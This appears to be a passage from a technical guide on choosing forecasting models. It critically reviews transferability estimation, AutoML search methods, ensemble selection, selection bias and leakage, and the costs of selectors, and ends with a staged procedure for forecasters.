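Fine-tuning brings back the computation of training, because a forecaster has to fine-tune a model before measuring how well the fine-tuned version performs. Transferability estimation tries to predict that performance beforehand. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (Yao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step system called TimeTic.

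1. Fine-tune candidate models on some reference datasets, and record each model's error before and after.
2. Describe sampled windows of each dataset with 20 features, selected from more than 700.
3. Describe each model with six numbers that measure the entropy of its internal values at different layers as it processes the data.
4. Give the resulting table to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, along with rows that describe the new dataset and the candidate models. TabPFN predicts the missing fine-tuned errors from the examples, without further training. Average the predictions for each model and rank the models.

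The six entropy values let TimeTic handle models that are not in its table by matching them to known models with similar entropy patterns. They improved its rank correlation by about 0.1 for known models on new datasets and by about 0.2 for new models on known datasets. Computing them requires running each candidate on the new data, so TimeTic isn't a data filter either.

Yao and colleagues tested this approach with ten models and ten datasets. The simplest alternative is to rank the models by zero-shot error and fine-tune the best one. The table compares the two approaches using weighted Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to the top places and is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one.

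| Horizon | TimeTic | Ranking by zero-shot error | Simple meta-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.305 | 0.157 | 0.053 |
| Medium | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.042 |
| Long | 0.319 | 0.279 | −0.089 |

TimeTic gave the best ranking at every horizon. The paper highlights a 30% improvement over zero-shot ranking, which matches its medium-horizon result. The improvement was larger at short horizons and only 14% at long ones. With just 100 windows from the new dataset, the improvement at long horizons disappeared (0.323 against 0.320). The meta-learner was a linear model adapted from AutoForecast, so its poor results are weak evidence about stronger meta-learners.

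The paper also reports an ordinary rank correlation of about 0.6. With ten models, this means a typical model's predicted rank is off by about two and a half places. That is accurate enough to make a shortlist, but not to pick the winner. Yao and colleagues don't report regret, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using TimeTic's first choice instead of the best model.

Predicting a model's error after fine-tuning is worthwhile only if fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned each of their smaller candidates with LoRA in two to seven minutes on one GPU. At that rate, trying ten models on one dataset takes 20 to 70 minutes, and the forecaster gets measured errors instead of predicted ones. TimeTic needs its own fine-tuning runs to fill its table, so it makes more sense for larger models or for someone with many datasets.

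The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of model. On a weather dataset with 21 series, Thierry and Rochet got better results by fine-tuning on those series alone than by adding a large collection of related series. Adding related series did help on small datasets.

TimeTic ranks fine-tuned models only against each other, so a forecaster still has to check whether fine-tuning helps. In the Karlsruhe study, fine-tuning often made forecasts worse, and on several GIFT-Eval tasks every model that Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned did worse than their tournament. This check should use a period left out of the fine-tuned model's training data. In their tournament, Thierry and Rochet accepted a candidate trained on the same series only if its backtest error was at least 12% lower than the best general model's.

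## Automated search over models and settings

Thierry and Rochet's tournament mostly compared models that were ready to use. An AutoML system also trains models on the user's own series, so it has to choose their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. These vary by model. For example, a neural network needs a learning rate and a number of layers, while exponential smoothing needs a type of trend. Researchers call the joint problem of choosing a model and its hyperparameters CASH, for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization.

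### From candidates to a forecast

A typical run has five steps.

1. Build a list of candidates, such as statistical models, gradient boosting, neural networks and pretrained models.
2. Try different settings for each candidate.
3. Score every trial on a backtest.
4. Stop when the time limit or the allowed number of trials runs out.
5. Keep the best candidate or combine several, and forecast from the full history.

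The simplest way to do step 2 is to draw settings at random. *Bayesian optimization* instead uses the results of earlier trials. It fits a statistical model that predicts each untried setting's error, with an uncertainty, then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the lowest error so far. Suppose that lowest error is 0.82. One untried setting has a predicted error of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is 0.004 for the first and 0.027 for the second, so the search tries the second.

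In *TSGym*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared random search with the Bayesian optimizer Optuna on nine datasets. Optuna had 400 runs per dataset, the first 200 of them random, while random search had between 623 and 3,976. Optuna's runs had a lower median error on all nine datasets. Its best run was better than random search's best on five datasets and at most about 2% worse on the other four.

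*Successive halving* saves time by giving weak candidates less training. It trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training time for the rest, and repeats. With 16 candidates and rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes per candidate, each round takes 16 minutes and the whole search takes 80. Training all 16 candidates for 16 minutes each would take 256 minutes. The method may drop a good candidate that starts slowly. For example, if the early rounds use only six months of history to save time, they can eliminate a model that needs a full year to learn the seasonal pattern.

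### Greedy ensemble selection

For step 5, many systems use an algorithm that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2004.

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For each candidate, calculate the backtest error of the average forecast if one more copy of that candidate joined the ensemble.
3. Add the candidate that gives the lowest error. The same candidate can join more than once.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the ensemble from the best round.

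A candidate's weight is its share of the copies. Suppose three models make these errors (forecast minus actual value) on four held-out steps.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 | −4 | +4 | 4 |
| B | +5 | +5 | −5 | +5 | 5 |
| C | −8 | −8 | +4 | −4 | 6 |

The next table gives the ensemble's error after each possible addition.

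| Round | Add A | Add B | Add C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | A |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 | C |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 | A |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 | C |

The error is lowest after round 3, so A gets a weight of 2/3, C gets 1/3 and B gets 0. Model C is the worst on its own, but its errors mostly cancel A's. Model B's errors follow the same pattern as A's but are larger. Unlike FFORMA, which predicts weights from the features of a series, this algorithm uses only the errors on the data at hand. The final error of 0.67 is too optimistic because the weights were chosen on the same four steps.

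### AutoGluon-TimeSeries

AutoGluon-TimeSeries is the forecasting module of AutoGluon, Amazon's open-source AutoML library. Users usually start from a preset, which fixes the list of candidate models. According to AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, a tutorial last run in November 2026, the medium, high and best quality presets combine Chronos models with other forecasting models. The "chronos2" preset runs only Chronos-2, zero-shot, and skips model selection, so it amounts to a fixed default.

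AutoGluon added Chronos-2 in *Version 1.5.0*, and the release notes recommend it as a strong default when there is little training data. It can also be one of several candidate models, either zero-shot or fine-tuned. TimesFM-3 has since overtaken it on GIFT-Eval.

In the tutorial's logs, AutoGluon had a 60-second limit for two candidates and allowed the first up to half of it. The first finished in about seven seconds, so the second could use the remaining 53. With ten candidates and a five-minute limit, equal shares would give the first candidate 30 seconds. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 took 267 seconds in the tutorial, so a short limit can cut off a slow candidate long before it finishes.

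The tutorial scores its candidates on a single backtest window. Since version 1.5, AutoGluon can also choose the number of windows and how often to retrain between them. Retraining for each of five windows takes about five times as much training as fitting a model once and scoring it on all five. But a model fitted only once is out of date by the last window.

AutoGluon reports that version 1.5 beat version 1.4 in up to 80% of comparisons and did better in 10 minutes than version 1.4 did in two hours. The release notes don't give the forecast errors, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also don't show how much of it came from Chronos-2 and how much from the new ways to combine forecasts, which include separate weights for each series and ensembles of ensembles.

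AutoGluon relies more on combining different models than on tuning each one. AutoTS, an open-source library from 2020, searches more extensively, using a genetic algorithm that recombines the settings of candidates that scored well. *TRACE-CASH* (Huang, Wu and Tseng, 2026) reports that auto-sktime uses Bayesian optimization, starts from earlier results and tests candidates on small budgets. AutoAI-TS builds pipelines from several classes of model and ranks them.

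### Building a network from parts

The TSGym system builds new neural networks from parts of published ones. Each network involves 16 design choices, such as how to normalize the input, whether to separate the trend and which type of network to use, giving almost eight million possible combinations. Liang and colleagues trained a random sample of these on past datasets, then trained a small network to predict how each combination would rank on a new dataset. TSGym then trains only the combination with the best predicted rank on the new data. It is therefore a meta-learner whose search takes place before the new data arrive.

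Many of the same researchers followed this with TSCOMP, described in *Beyond Holistic Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). TSCOMP is based on more than 20,000 training runs and combines the five networks with the best predicted ranks. The table gives mean squared errors on standardized data, averaged over four horizons.

| Dataset | TSGym | TSCOMP | AutoGluon | AutoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
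| ETTh1 (transformer) | 0.426 | 0.407 | 0.503 | 0.981 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.327 |
| Road traffic | 0.435 | 0.405 | 0.555 | 0.739 |
| Weather | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.236 | 0.519 |
| Exchange rates | 0.410 | Not given | 0.330 | 0.588 |

TSGym had a lower error than AutoGluon on eight of nine datasets, and TSCOMP did on all seven of its long-horizon datasets. But neither comparison ran the rival systems at their strongest settings. To save computation, TSGym ran AutoGluon on its "high quality" preset instead of "best quality", and AutoTS on "superfast". TSCOMP reports the same figures for both systems, so it probably reused those runs, which predate the addition of Chronos-2 to AutoGluon. The runs also left other settings at their defaults, and by default AutoGluon selects models by the accuracy of their quantile forecasts, not by squared error.

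Results on the M4 series also suggest that AutoGluon and AutoTS were not well configured. On the competition's combined score, where lower is better, TSGym scored 0.872, AutoGluon 0.95 and AutoTS 2.002. Even the simple average of exponential smoothing forecasts from 2018 (0.898) beat AutoGluon and AutoTS, although AutoGluon includes exponential smoothing among its candidates. FFORMA (0.838) beat all three systems and TSCOMP (0.869). Researchers often run competing systems on reduced presets when they test a new one, so readers should check the settings before trusting a large lead.

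Liang and colleagues also timed the systems on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96 steps, using eight A800 graphics processors.

| System | Offline time | Time on the new dataset | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTS | None | 741 s | 0.604 |
| AutoGluon | None | 1,102 s | 0.410 |
| auto-sklearn | None | 1,795 s | 1.652 |
| TimeFuse, zero-shot | 0.35 h | 1,276 s | 0.369 |
| TSCOMP, reduced | 5.8 h | 163 s | 0.361 |
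| TSCOMP, full | 22.5 h | 333 s | 0.362 |

Auto-sklearn is a general AutoML system for tabular data, which explains its large error. TimeFuse uses the features of each input window to weight several trained models. The reduced version of TSCOMP, which leaves out three of the design choices, takes almost 16 minutes less than AutoGluon on each new dataset, so it saves enough time to make up for its offline stage after about 22 datasets. The full version needs about 105 datasets to do the same and was no more accurate. These figures come from one dataset and one horizon, so differences as small as the one between TSCOMP and TimeFuse could easily reverse on another dataset or horizon.

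The TSCOMP runs also suggest spending the most search time on normalization, which rescales each input window by its own average and spread. Normalization accounted for 63% of the explained variation in error, while all network architecture choices together accounted for 8%. However, the analysis explained only 27% of the total variation, so normalization accounts for about a sixth of it. Much of the rest could come from combinations of settings or from luck in training.

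### Comparing the search methods

Most AutoML systems differ in both their candidates and their search methods, so it is hard to tell which explains a good result. Huang and colleagues compared seven search methods using the same nine neural network families, the same backtests and 200 trials per method on each of 41 tasks. They repeated each search with three random seeds.

The paper's own method, TRACE-CASH, uses reinforcement learning. One small network proposes a model, and three others propose its settings based on the results so far. Fixed rules give every model a trial and restart exploration when progress stalls. The table gives average ranks by MASE on the test data, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. The first two columns average the ranks over all trials in each column's period.

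| Search method | Trials 1–75 | Trials 76–200 | After trial 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.15 | 4.81 | 5.24 |
| SMAC3 (Bayesian) | 4.15 | 3.44 | 3.59 |
| TPE (Bayesian) | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| SLLMBO (language model with TPE) | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.37 |
| TRACE-CASH | 3.75 | 3.16 | 2.93 |

SMAC3 was no better than random search in the first 75 trials but clearly better after that. The method with a language model was best early on, probably because the model could suggest sensible settings before there were many results to learn from. The paper gives only ranks, not errors or running times, so the size of TRACE-CASH's lead is unknown. The researchers also tested TRACE-CASH only as a whole, so it is unclear how much the learned part adds to the fixed rules.

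Another approach uses a language model to design the candidates. In *GenAutoML* (Poikarayil, Schockaert and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 writes the code for new neural networks. The system runs each network on dummy data, sends any error messages back to Llama 3 to fix the code, and then tunes the network with Optuna. All the networks passed the dummy-data check within five attempts.

The generated code worked, but DLinear had a lower error than every generated network in the main comparison, on all three datasets. The paper's showcase network, built around trigonometric functions, had an error of 1.137 on ETTh1, compared with 0.989 for DLinear. It also had 16 times as many parameters and took 196 seconds to design and tune, compared with 127 seconds to tune DLinear. The paper emphasizes that the network runs about 100,000 times faster than an early Chronos model, but DLinear is just as fast.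 Llama 3 is now old, and a current model might design better networks.

One of the poor results came from input normalization, which GenAutoML applies to every generated network as a safeguard and doesn't include in its search. Switching it off cut one network's error on the weather data from 3.787 to 1.426, below DLinear's 1.783, but nearly doubled the same network's error on ETTh1.

### How a search can go wrong

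#### The luckiest candidate

The winner of a backtest usually looks better than it is, because the search picks the lowest score and some low scores are luck. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true MASE of 0.80, and their scores on one backtest window vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner would score about 0.69 on the backtest but still average 0.80 on new data.

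| Candidates | Winner's expected score, one window | Winner's expected score, ten windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| 50 | 0.688 | 0.764 |
| 200 | 0.663 | 0.757 |

The calculation assumes the scores are independent and normally distributed. Similar models tend to do well on the same windows, so the bias is usually smaller in practice.

The search can also pick the wrong candidate by chance. If one of the 50 candidates has a true MASE of 0.76 and the rest have 0.80, the search picks the better one only about 9% of the time with one window and about 61% with ten.

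The forecaster should keep a later period out of the search and use it only once, to get an estimate of the chosen model's error that isn't biased by the search. To reduce wrong choices, the forecaster can use more windows, try fewer near-duplicates, or keep a trusted default unless another model is clearly better. Thierry and Rochet's 12% margin for models trained on the same series is an example of the last option.

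#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast origin gets into training or selection. A general AutoML system that splits rows at random will train on Tuesday and Thursday to predict Wednesday. Scaling a series by its average over the whole dataset also causes leakage, because that average includes future values.

Covariates can leak future information into a backtest in a less obvious way. AutoGluon's tutorial forecasts the next day's electricity use in 41 buildings, and supplying that day's air temperature reduced the error by about 32%. The temperatures appear to be recorded values. A real user would have only a weather forecast, so they would probably gain less. A search on such data can favor models that rely heavily on the weather. To avoid this, a backtest should use the weather forecasts that were available at the time.

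#### Changing data

The same tutorial shows how much results can change from one window to the next. Its backtest covered one day and its test the following day. Between the two, Chronos-2's MASE fell from 0.817 to 0.696, while the MASE of the older Chronos-Bolt, which did not use the weather data, rose from 1.086 to 1.278.

Chronos-2 was better on both days, so the choice between these two was easy. The zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of Chronos-2 were much closer. The zero-shot version scored better in the backtest (0.817 against 0.846), but the fine-tuned one did better the next day (0.688 against 0.696), so picking the backtest winner gave a score only 0.008 worse.

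#### Unfinished searches

When time runs out, the search can choose only from the candidates it has scored. It may select a fast model because the slower ones never finished, so users should check the log for candidates that AutoML skipped or stopped early.

There is more evidence about short time limits for tabular data than for forecasting. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) tested 11 AutoML frameworks on 104 tasks with limits of 5 to 60 minutes. The frameworks' rankings hardly changed between time limits, with correlations above 0.96. But GAMA and TPOT, which use evolutionary search without prior results, did not always beat a tuned random forest. According to the paper, such a search is effectively random if it runs out of time while still scoring its initial random candidates.

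Stopping the search early when scores no longer improved often saved time and sometimes improved accuracy, but in other cases it cut off searches that were still making progress.

### Starting from past results

A search can avoid some of these early random trials by warm-starting, which means starting with settings that worked on similar data. AutoGluon's version for tabular data starts from a fixed portfolio of settings that did well on past datasets. Campero Jurado and colleagues suggest that this may be why it ranked first at every time limit.

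In *Neural Architecture and Hyperparameter Selection through Meta-Learning on Time Series*, Moeini, Vox and colleagues used the results of past forecasting searches to train a surrogate, a model that predicts the error of an architecture and its settings from measurements of the data. The searches covered 20 neural architectures. For each architecture on each dataset, HEBO, a Bayesian optimizer, ran 128 trials.

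For a new dataset, the system finds the past dataset with the most similar measurements and takes the architecture that did best there. The surrogate then predicts the error for many combinations of settings, and the system recommends the five with the lowest predicted error.

The researchers tested this on eight forecasting datasets, each time training the surrogate on the other seven. Compared with a new HEBO search, the recommendations had errors 21% to 35% lower on four datasets and 5% to 39% higher on the other four. Overall, the difference was not statistically significant. The recommendations took about 5% as long as a HEBO search, not counting the roughly 18,000 trials used to train each surrogate.

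Four of the datasets come from only two electricity transformers, each sampled at two rates, so they are not independent tests, as in the Karlsruhe data. The recommendations did better than HEBO at both rates for one transformer and worse at both for the other. When the researchers held out one of these datasets, the surrogate could still learn from the same transformer's data at the other rate.

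The study used the recommendations in place of a search. Using them as the first five trials of a Bayesian optimizer would be safer, because the search could then move away from a bad recommendation.

### Trimming the candidate list with a data filter

A data filter could remove candidates between the first two steps of a run, before the system spends time on them. This could save a lot of time when one candidate is slow. In AutoGluon's tutorial, fine-tuning took up most of a 282-second run, but the backtest chose the zero-shot model. A filter that ruled out fine-tuning would have led to the same choice in less than 10 seconds.

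A filter could also choose a setting, such as whether to normalize the data. In the TSGym study, Liang and colleagues measured how much each dataset's distribution shifts over time. Normalization improved results at every horizon on the six datasets with the largest shifts, and worsened them at every horizon on two air quality datasets with almost no shift. This suggests normalizing only when the shift is large. But the rule may not hold for every model, because one of GenAutoML's networks did much better without normalization on the weather data, which is among those six datasets.

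Some evidence suggests that many of the candidates in a search are unnecessary. The reduced version of TSCOMP was as accurate as the full one on ETTh1. On seven datasets, adding recurrent networks and transformers to TSCOMP's simpler candidates made little difference overall. In both cases, however, the researchers removed the same candidates for every dataset, based on past results rather than measurements of the new series.

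The system by Moeini and colleagues comes closer, since it uses such measurements to choose one of 20 architectures. But it also needs records of past searches, which makes it a meta-learner. None of these studies measured what a data filter alone adds to an AutoML search. Researchers could run the same search with and without the filter, under the same time limit, and compare the errors on later data. They would also need to run it on a randomly shortened list of the same length, because any shorter list leaves more time for each remaining candidate.

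## Comparing costs and combining the methods

Wang and colleagues include a table comparing ways to choose a model. They rate their own filter as fast, testing candidates on a validation subset as medium, meta-learning as slow and AutoML as very slow. The table gives no timings, and each rating combines work that happens at different times and that different people may do.

### Four kinds of cost

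For forecasts that a company repeats every day or week, *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) divides the computation into experimenting to find a model, training it, and producing forecasts. A comparison of selectors needs a slightly different breakdown:

- the offline cost (O), which someone pays once for all later datasets
- the cost per new dataset (S), such as a backtest or a search
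- the cost per forecast (c)
- the cost of a wrong choice, which is the regret (r) multiplied by what one unit of error costs the user (v).

With D datasets and F forecasts for each, the average cost of a forecast is

O ÷ (D × F) + S ÷ F + c + v × r.

Suppose a selector takes six hours to build, one minute to apply to each new dataset and 0.01 seconds per forecast. The computing time averages 217 seconds per forecast for 100 forecasts on one dataset, but 0.06 seconds for 10,000 forecasts on each of 50 datasets. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026), whose method uses extra computation with pretrained models but does not retrain them, therefore reports timings for several numbers of forecasts.

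The next table sets the speed ratings beside costs from earlier sections.

| Procedure | Rating | Offline cost | Cost per new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter using Ω | Fast | Running 51 models on 28 datasets | Seconds |
| Validation subset | Medium | None | Seconds if all candidates are pretrained |
| Meta-learning | Slow | About 6 hours (AutoForecast or reduced TSCOMP) | 2 seconds (AutoForecast), 163 seconds with training (TSCOMP) |
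| AutoML | Very slow | None | 18 minutes (AutoGluon on ETTh1) |

A trained meta-learner is also fast to use. The filter seems to need less computation because the people who ran the GIFT-Eval benchmark had already done the offline work. The total computing time for that benchmark is unknown, but *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* produced a simpler filter from 8,100 runs that took about four hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and one hour on an ordinary processor, close to the six hours for AutoForecast's table. The ratings compare a filter that someone else has built with a meta-learner that the forecaster still has to build.

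Validation is also faster than its rating suggests if the candidates are pretrained. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares models over 48 forecast origins. The pretrained model Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds for all 48, so using a filter to avoid that backtest would save almost no time. Automatic ARIMA took 17 minutes, and a neural network called TFT took 55 minutes with weather data. Chronos-2 was the most accurate a week ahead, while TFT with weather data was the least accurate of the trained models.

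AutoML's running time depends mostly on the time limit the user sets, so it is "very slow" only when that limit is long.

### When routing saves computing time

A filter can also save time on every forecast by sending some series to a model that needs less computation. *The Complexity Router* gives a formula for the average cost per series:

E[C] = α × C_FM + (1 − α) × C_spec + ε

Here α is the share of series that go to the pretrained model, C_FM is the cost of one pretrained forecast, C_spec is the cost of one specialist forecast, and ε is the cost of measuring the series. Using the pretrained model for everything costs C_FM per series. If one specialist forecast counts as one unit, routing is cheaper when

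C_FM ÷ C_spec > 1 + ε ÷ (1 − α).

Measuring a series took about 0.9 milliseconds and a forecast from DLinear, the specialist model, took 0.13, so measuring takes about as long as seven specialist forecasts. The router sent about 31% of the M4 series to the pretrained model. Routing is therefore faster than running the pretrained model on every series only if a pretrained forecast takes more than about 11 times as long as a specialist forecast.

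| Cost of a pretrained forecast, in specialist calls | Cost of routing, relative to always using the pretrained model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

At a ratio of 10, measuring the series costs more than the router saves. At very high ratios, the relative cost approaches 31%, the share of series the router still sends to the pretrained model.

The researchers measured a ratio far higher than 11, but their pretrained models may have processed one series at a time. On an older GPU, TimesFM 2.5 handled 3.5 series per second and Chronos 0.6. Shchur and colleagues report a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series for Chronos-2 and 0.2 seconds for TiRex, or 8 and 2 milliseconds per series. These times are about 62 and 15 times DLinear's 0.13 milliseconds, so routing would cost 44% and 81% as much as using the pretrained model for every series. The percentages are rough because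 the timings come from different machines and an hour on a GPU costs more than an hour on an ordinary processor.

The formula also leaves out training the specialist and running the pretrained model on the calibration series. Routing avoids about 0.69 pretrained calls per forecast, so it takes about 2,500 forecasts to save as many calls as the 1,690 used for calibration.

### Classical methods can be slow

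Wang and colleagues recommend ARIMA or DLinear at low Ω partly because they expect these models to need less computation. This is true of DLinear once it is trained, but not of automatic ARIMA, which tries many settings on every series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (September 2026) found that automatic ARIMA took a median of 54 times as long per series as a pretrained model. The multiple ranged from 5 on weekly series to 2,689 on hourly weather data. The search slows down on long series with long seasonal cycles, whereas a pretrained model makes one pass through the data.

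| Model | Median seconds per series | Hours for a million series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt Small | 0.013 | 3.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.018 | 5.0 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.027 | 7.5 |
| Theta | 0.043 | 12 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.136 | 38 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.848 | 1,069 |

Dividing the figures in the table gives multiples larger than 54, such as 308 for Chronos-Bolt Small, so the multiple depends on the pretrained model and the averaging method. Some TimesFM and Moirai runs also had to use a CPU instead of a GPU, which affected their times.

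Automatic ARIMA's extra running time did not make it more accurate. The best pretrained model had a lower error in all seven groups, although the difference on exchange rates was not significant. Theta takes about a ninetieth of the time automatic ARIMA does and had a better average rank in five groups, so it is a better first baseline.

Other benchmarks show the same pattern. On fev-bench, automatic ARIMA, automatic ETS and a statistical ensemble each exceeded a six-hour limit on some tasks. Ansari and colleagues report a median time of 827 seconds for TFT, which needs training, and 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2. TFT's error was 32% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and Chronos-2's was 47% lower. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) concludes from 17,010 experiments on energy data that pretrained models have no computational drawback compared with machine learning on hand-built features.

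### Three budgets

*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) measures cost by computing time because companies usually forecast on cloud services that charge by use. The three examples below convert computing time into money in the same way and add staff time. The prices, staff hours and losses are invented, so readers will need to replace them with their own.

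- A GPU costs $2 an hour, an ordinary processor core $0.05 and a member of staff $100.
- Losses from forecast errors fall in proportion to the error, so a 1% lower error saves 1% of the loss.
- The fixed default is Chronos-2, at the speed that Shchur and colleagues report. A newer default would change the times but probably not the conclusions.

To break even, a selector must improve accuracy by its extra cost divided by the loss from the default model's errors. For comparison, the router improved accuracy by about 2% on M4 Daily, and TimeRouter improved it by about 3% over the best model in its pool.

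#### One dataset, forecast once

Suppose the dataset is the size of ETTh1, with seven hourly series, and errors in the default forecast would cost $20,000. Applying a published filter takes one hour of staff time, setting up AutoML or a ready-made meta-learner takes four hours, and building a meta-learner takes 80 hours. The computing times for AutoML and the meta-learner are the ones Liang and colleagues measured for AutoGluon and the reduced version of TSCOMP on eight GPUs.

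| Procedure | Computing time | Extra cost | Accuracy gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | About 1 second | None | None |
| Published filter | About 1 second | $100 | 0.5% |
| Ready-made meta-learner | 3 minutes | $401 | 2% |
| New meta-learner | 5.8 hours | $8,094 | 40% |
| AutoML | 18 minutes | $405 | 2% |

Staff time makes up almost all of the extra cost. AutoML takes about a thousand times as long to run as the default but adds only $5 to the computing bill. With this much money at stake, AutoML and a ready-made meta-learner would roughly break even if they achieved the gains above, and building a meta-learner would not be worth the cost. The filter needs a smaller gain to break even, but the evidence for published thresholds gives little reason to expect even that.

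A better use of the first hour is to compare the default with a few simple models. In the Karlsruhe study, ARIMA's error on M3-Monthly was 71% below that of the best zero-shot model. Here, finding such a case would save about $14,000, so an hour of checking per dataset pays for itself if one such case is found in every 140 datasets.

#### Fifty new datasets a year

Now suppose 50 such datasets arrive each year, each with $20,000 at stake. The setup hours are the same, but the company pays for them only once. AutoML and the meta-learners also need 15 minutes of checking per dataset.

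| Procedure | Computing time per year | Extra cost in the first year | Accuracy gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | About 1 minute | None | None |
| Published filter | About 1 minute | $100 | 0.01% |
| Ready-made meta-learner | 2.3 hours | $1,690 | 0.2% |
| New meta-learner | 8.1 hours | $9,380 | 0.9% |
| AutoML | 15.3 hours | $1,900 | 0.2% |

All of these gains are now plausible, so the company should choose the procedure that improves its forecasts the most. Computing time is a poor guide to that choice. The new meta-learner, including its offline stage, uses about half as much as AutoML, but this saves only about $116. If staff time is included, the meta-learner would need about 1,800 datasets to become cheaper than AutoML, compared with 22 for computing time alone.

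A new meta-learner would also have few records to learn from, like the random forest in the Karlsruhe study. A company that uses AutoML can save every candidate model's forecasts, and after a few years it will have a performance table that took no extra computation.

#### A million series every night

Suppose a retailer forecasts a million series every night and its forecast errors cost $10 million a year. The filter sends 31% of series to Chronos-2 and the rest to DLinear. The meta-learner works like TimeRouter and runs pretrained models eight times per series. AutoML searches for four hours on eight GPUs once a month, and the five-model ensemble it chooses runs every night. All the pretrained models are as fast as Chronos-2, and each selector takes 80 hours of staff time to build.

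| Procedure | Computing time per night | Extra cost in the first year | Accuracy gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | 2.2 hours | None | None |
| Fitted filter | 1 hour | $6,900 | 0.07% |
| Meta-learner | 20.5 hours | $21,400 | 0.21% |
| AutoML | 11.1 hours, plus the monthly search | $15,300 | 0.15% |

The filter saves more than half the computing time, but this is worth only about $1,100 a year. If the filter raised the error by 0.02%, the retailer would lose more than it saved. The main reason to use a filter here is accuracy, and a million series are enough to measure a small improvement precisely.

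Two changes to the assumptions would reverse this. If errors cost only $50,000 a year, the filter would need a gain of 14%, AutoML 31% and the meta-learner 43%, so the default would be the best choice. If the pretrained model were as slow as Chronos was in the router's tests, forecasting a million series would take 463 GPU-hours every night, and the filter would save more than $200,000 a year in computing costs. Before building a filter, though, the retailer should try processing many series at once or switching to a faster model.

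The cost of ensembles also needs checking at this scale. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) calculates the cost of retail forecasts using cloud computing prices. On the VN1 dataset, ensembles chosen for accuracy were clearly more accurate than most single models, for a modest extra cost. On larger datasets, the trade-off between accuracy and cost was much sharper, and adding models did not improve accuracy proportionally.

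### A staged procedure

The budgets suggest starting with whatever takes the least staff time and continuing only while a further gain could pay for itself.

#### Stage 1: baselines and a default

A forecaster can first run the seasonal naive forecast, Theta and one current pretrained model over several rolling origins, giving the pretrained model as much history as it can use. The forecaster can then estimate what the remaining errors cost and work out the gain that would justify the next stage.

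*When to stop:* the default clearly beats the baselines, and any further work would need a gain of more than about 3%.

It is a sign of failure if a baseline beats the default or if the best model changes between the earlier and later origins. If a baseline wins, the next step is to use it for now and go on to the pilot. If the best model changes, the remedy is to add more origins or average the leading models.

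#### Stage 2: measurements

We recommend measuring length, the share of zeros, seasonal strength and Ω, and computing Ω on both the levels and the changes. The results are useful for finding faults in the data and for adding candidates, such as SBA for products that sell only occasionally, but we advise against using them to remove the baselines or the default.

*When to stop:* the measurements reveal no faults and suggest no new candidates. If the default also passed the first stage, keep it.

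A measurement is best left out of the choice of model if it tracks the errors of all the models but not the differences between them, or if a small change in data preparation moves it across a threshold.

#### Stage 3: a short pilot

Test the new candidates against the default on a sample of series. As in the Karlsruhe pilot, a small part of the data can be enough for training, except on short series. The number of test windows depends on the gain that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% significance level, a pilot needs about

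n = 7.8 × (standard deviation of the difference ÷ gain)²

independent windows. With a standard deviation of 20%, detecting a 5% gain takes about 125 windows, a 3% gain about 350 and a 2% gain about 780, so the pilot usually has to pool similar series.

The pilot can stop once the confidence interval for the gain lies entirely above or entirely below the gain needed to justify switching. If the required gain is 0.5%, an interval from 1% to 4% justifies switching, and one from −2% to 0.3% justifies keeping the default. An interval from −1% to 4% includes 0.5%, so the pilot needs more windows, or the default should stay if there is no budget for them.

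*Sign of failure:* the gain disappears at a later origin or comes from only a few series.

#### Stage 4: a search or router, where the stakes pay for it

It helps to widen the search in steps and score each step on data the search has not used. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) shows how quickly the gains from widening the search can shrink. The study ran automatic ARIMA on 50,045 monthly series and gradually raised the limit on model complexity.

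| Models in the search | MASE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.938 | 0.14 |
| 35 | 0.933 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 0.931 | 4.3 |
| 126 | 0.932 | 16 |
| 495 | 0.941 | 255 |

Going from 5 models to 15 lowered the error by 2.5% and took about a tenth of a second more per series. Going from 15 to 70 lowered it by another 0.7% but took about four seconds more per series. For the retailer with a million series, those four seconds would cost about $21,000 a year and save about $75,000, if its series behaved like these. The search would also need about 144 processor cores to finish in an eight-hour night. Beyond 70 models, the error rose.

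*When to stop:* the last step saved less than it cost.

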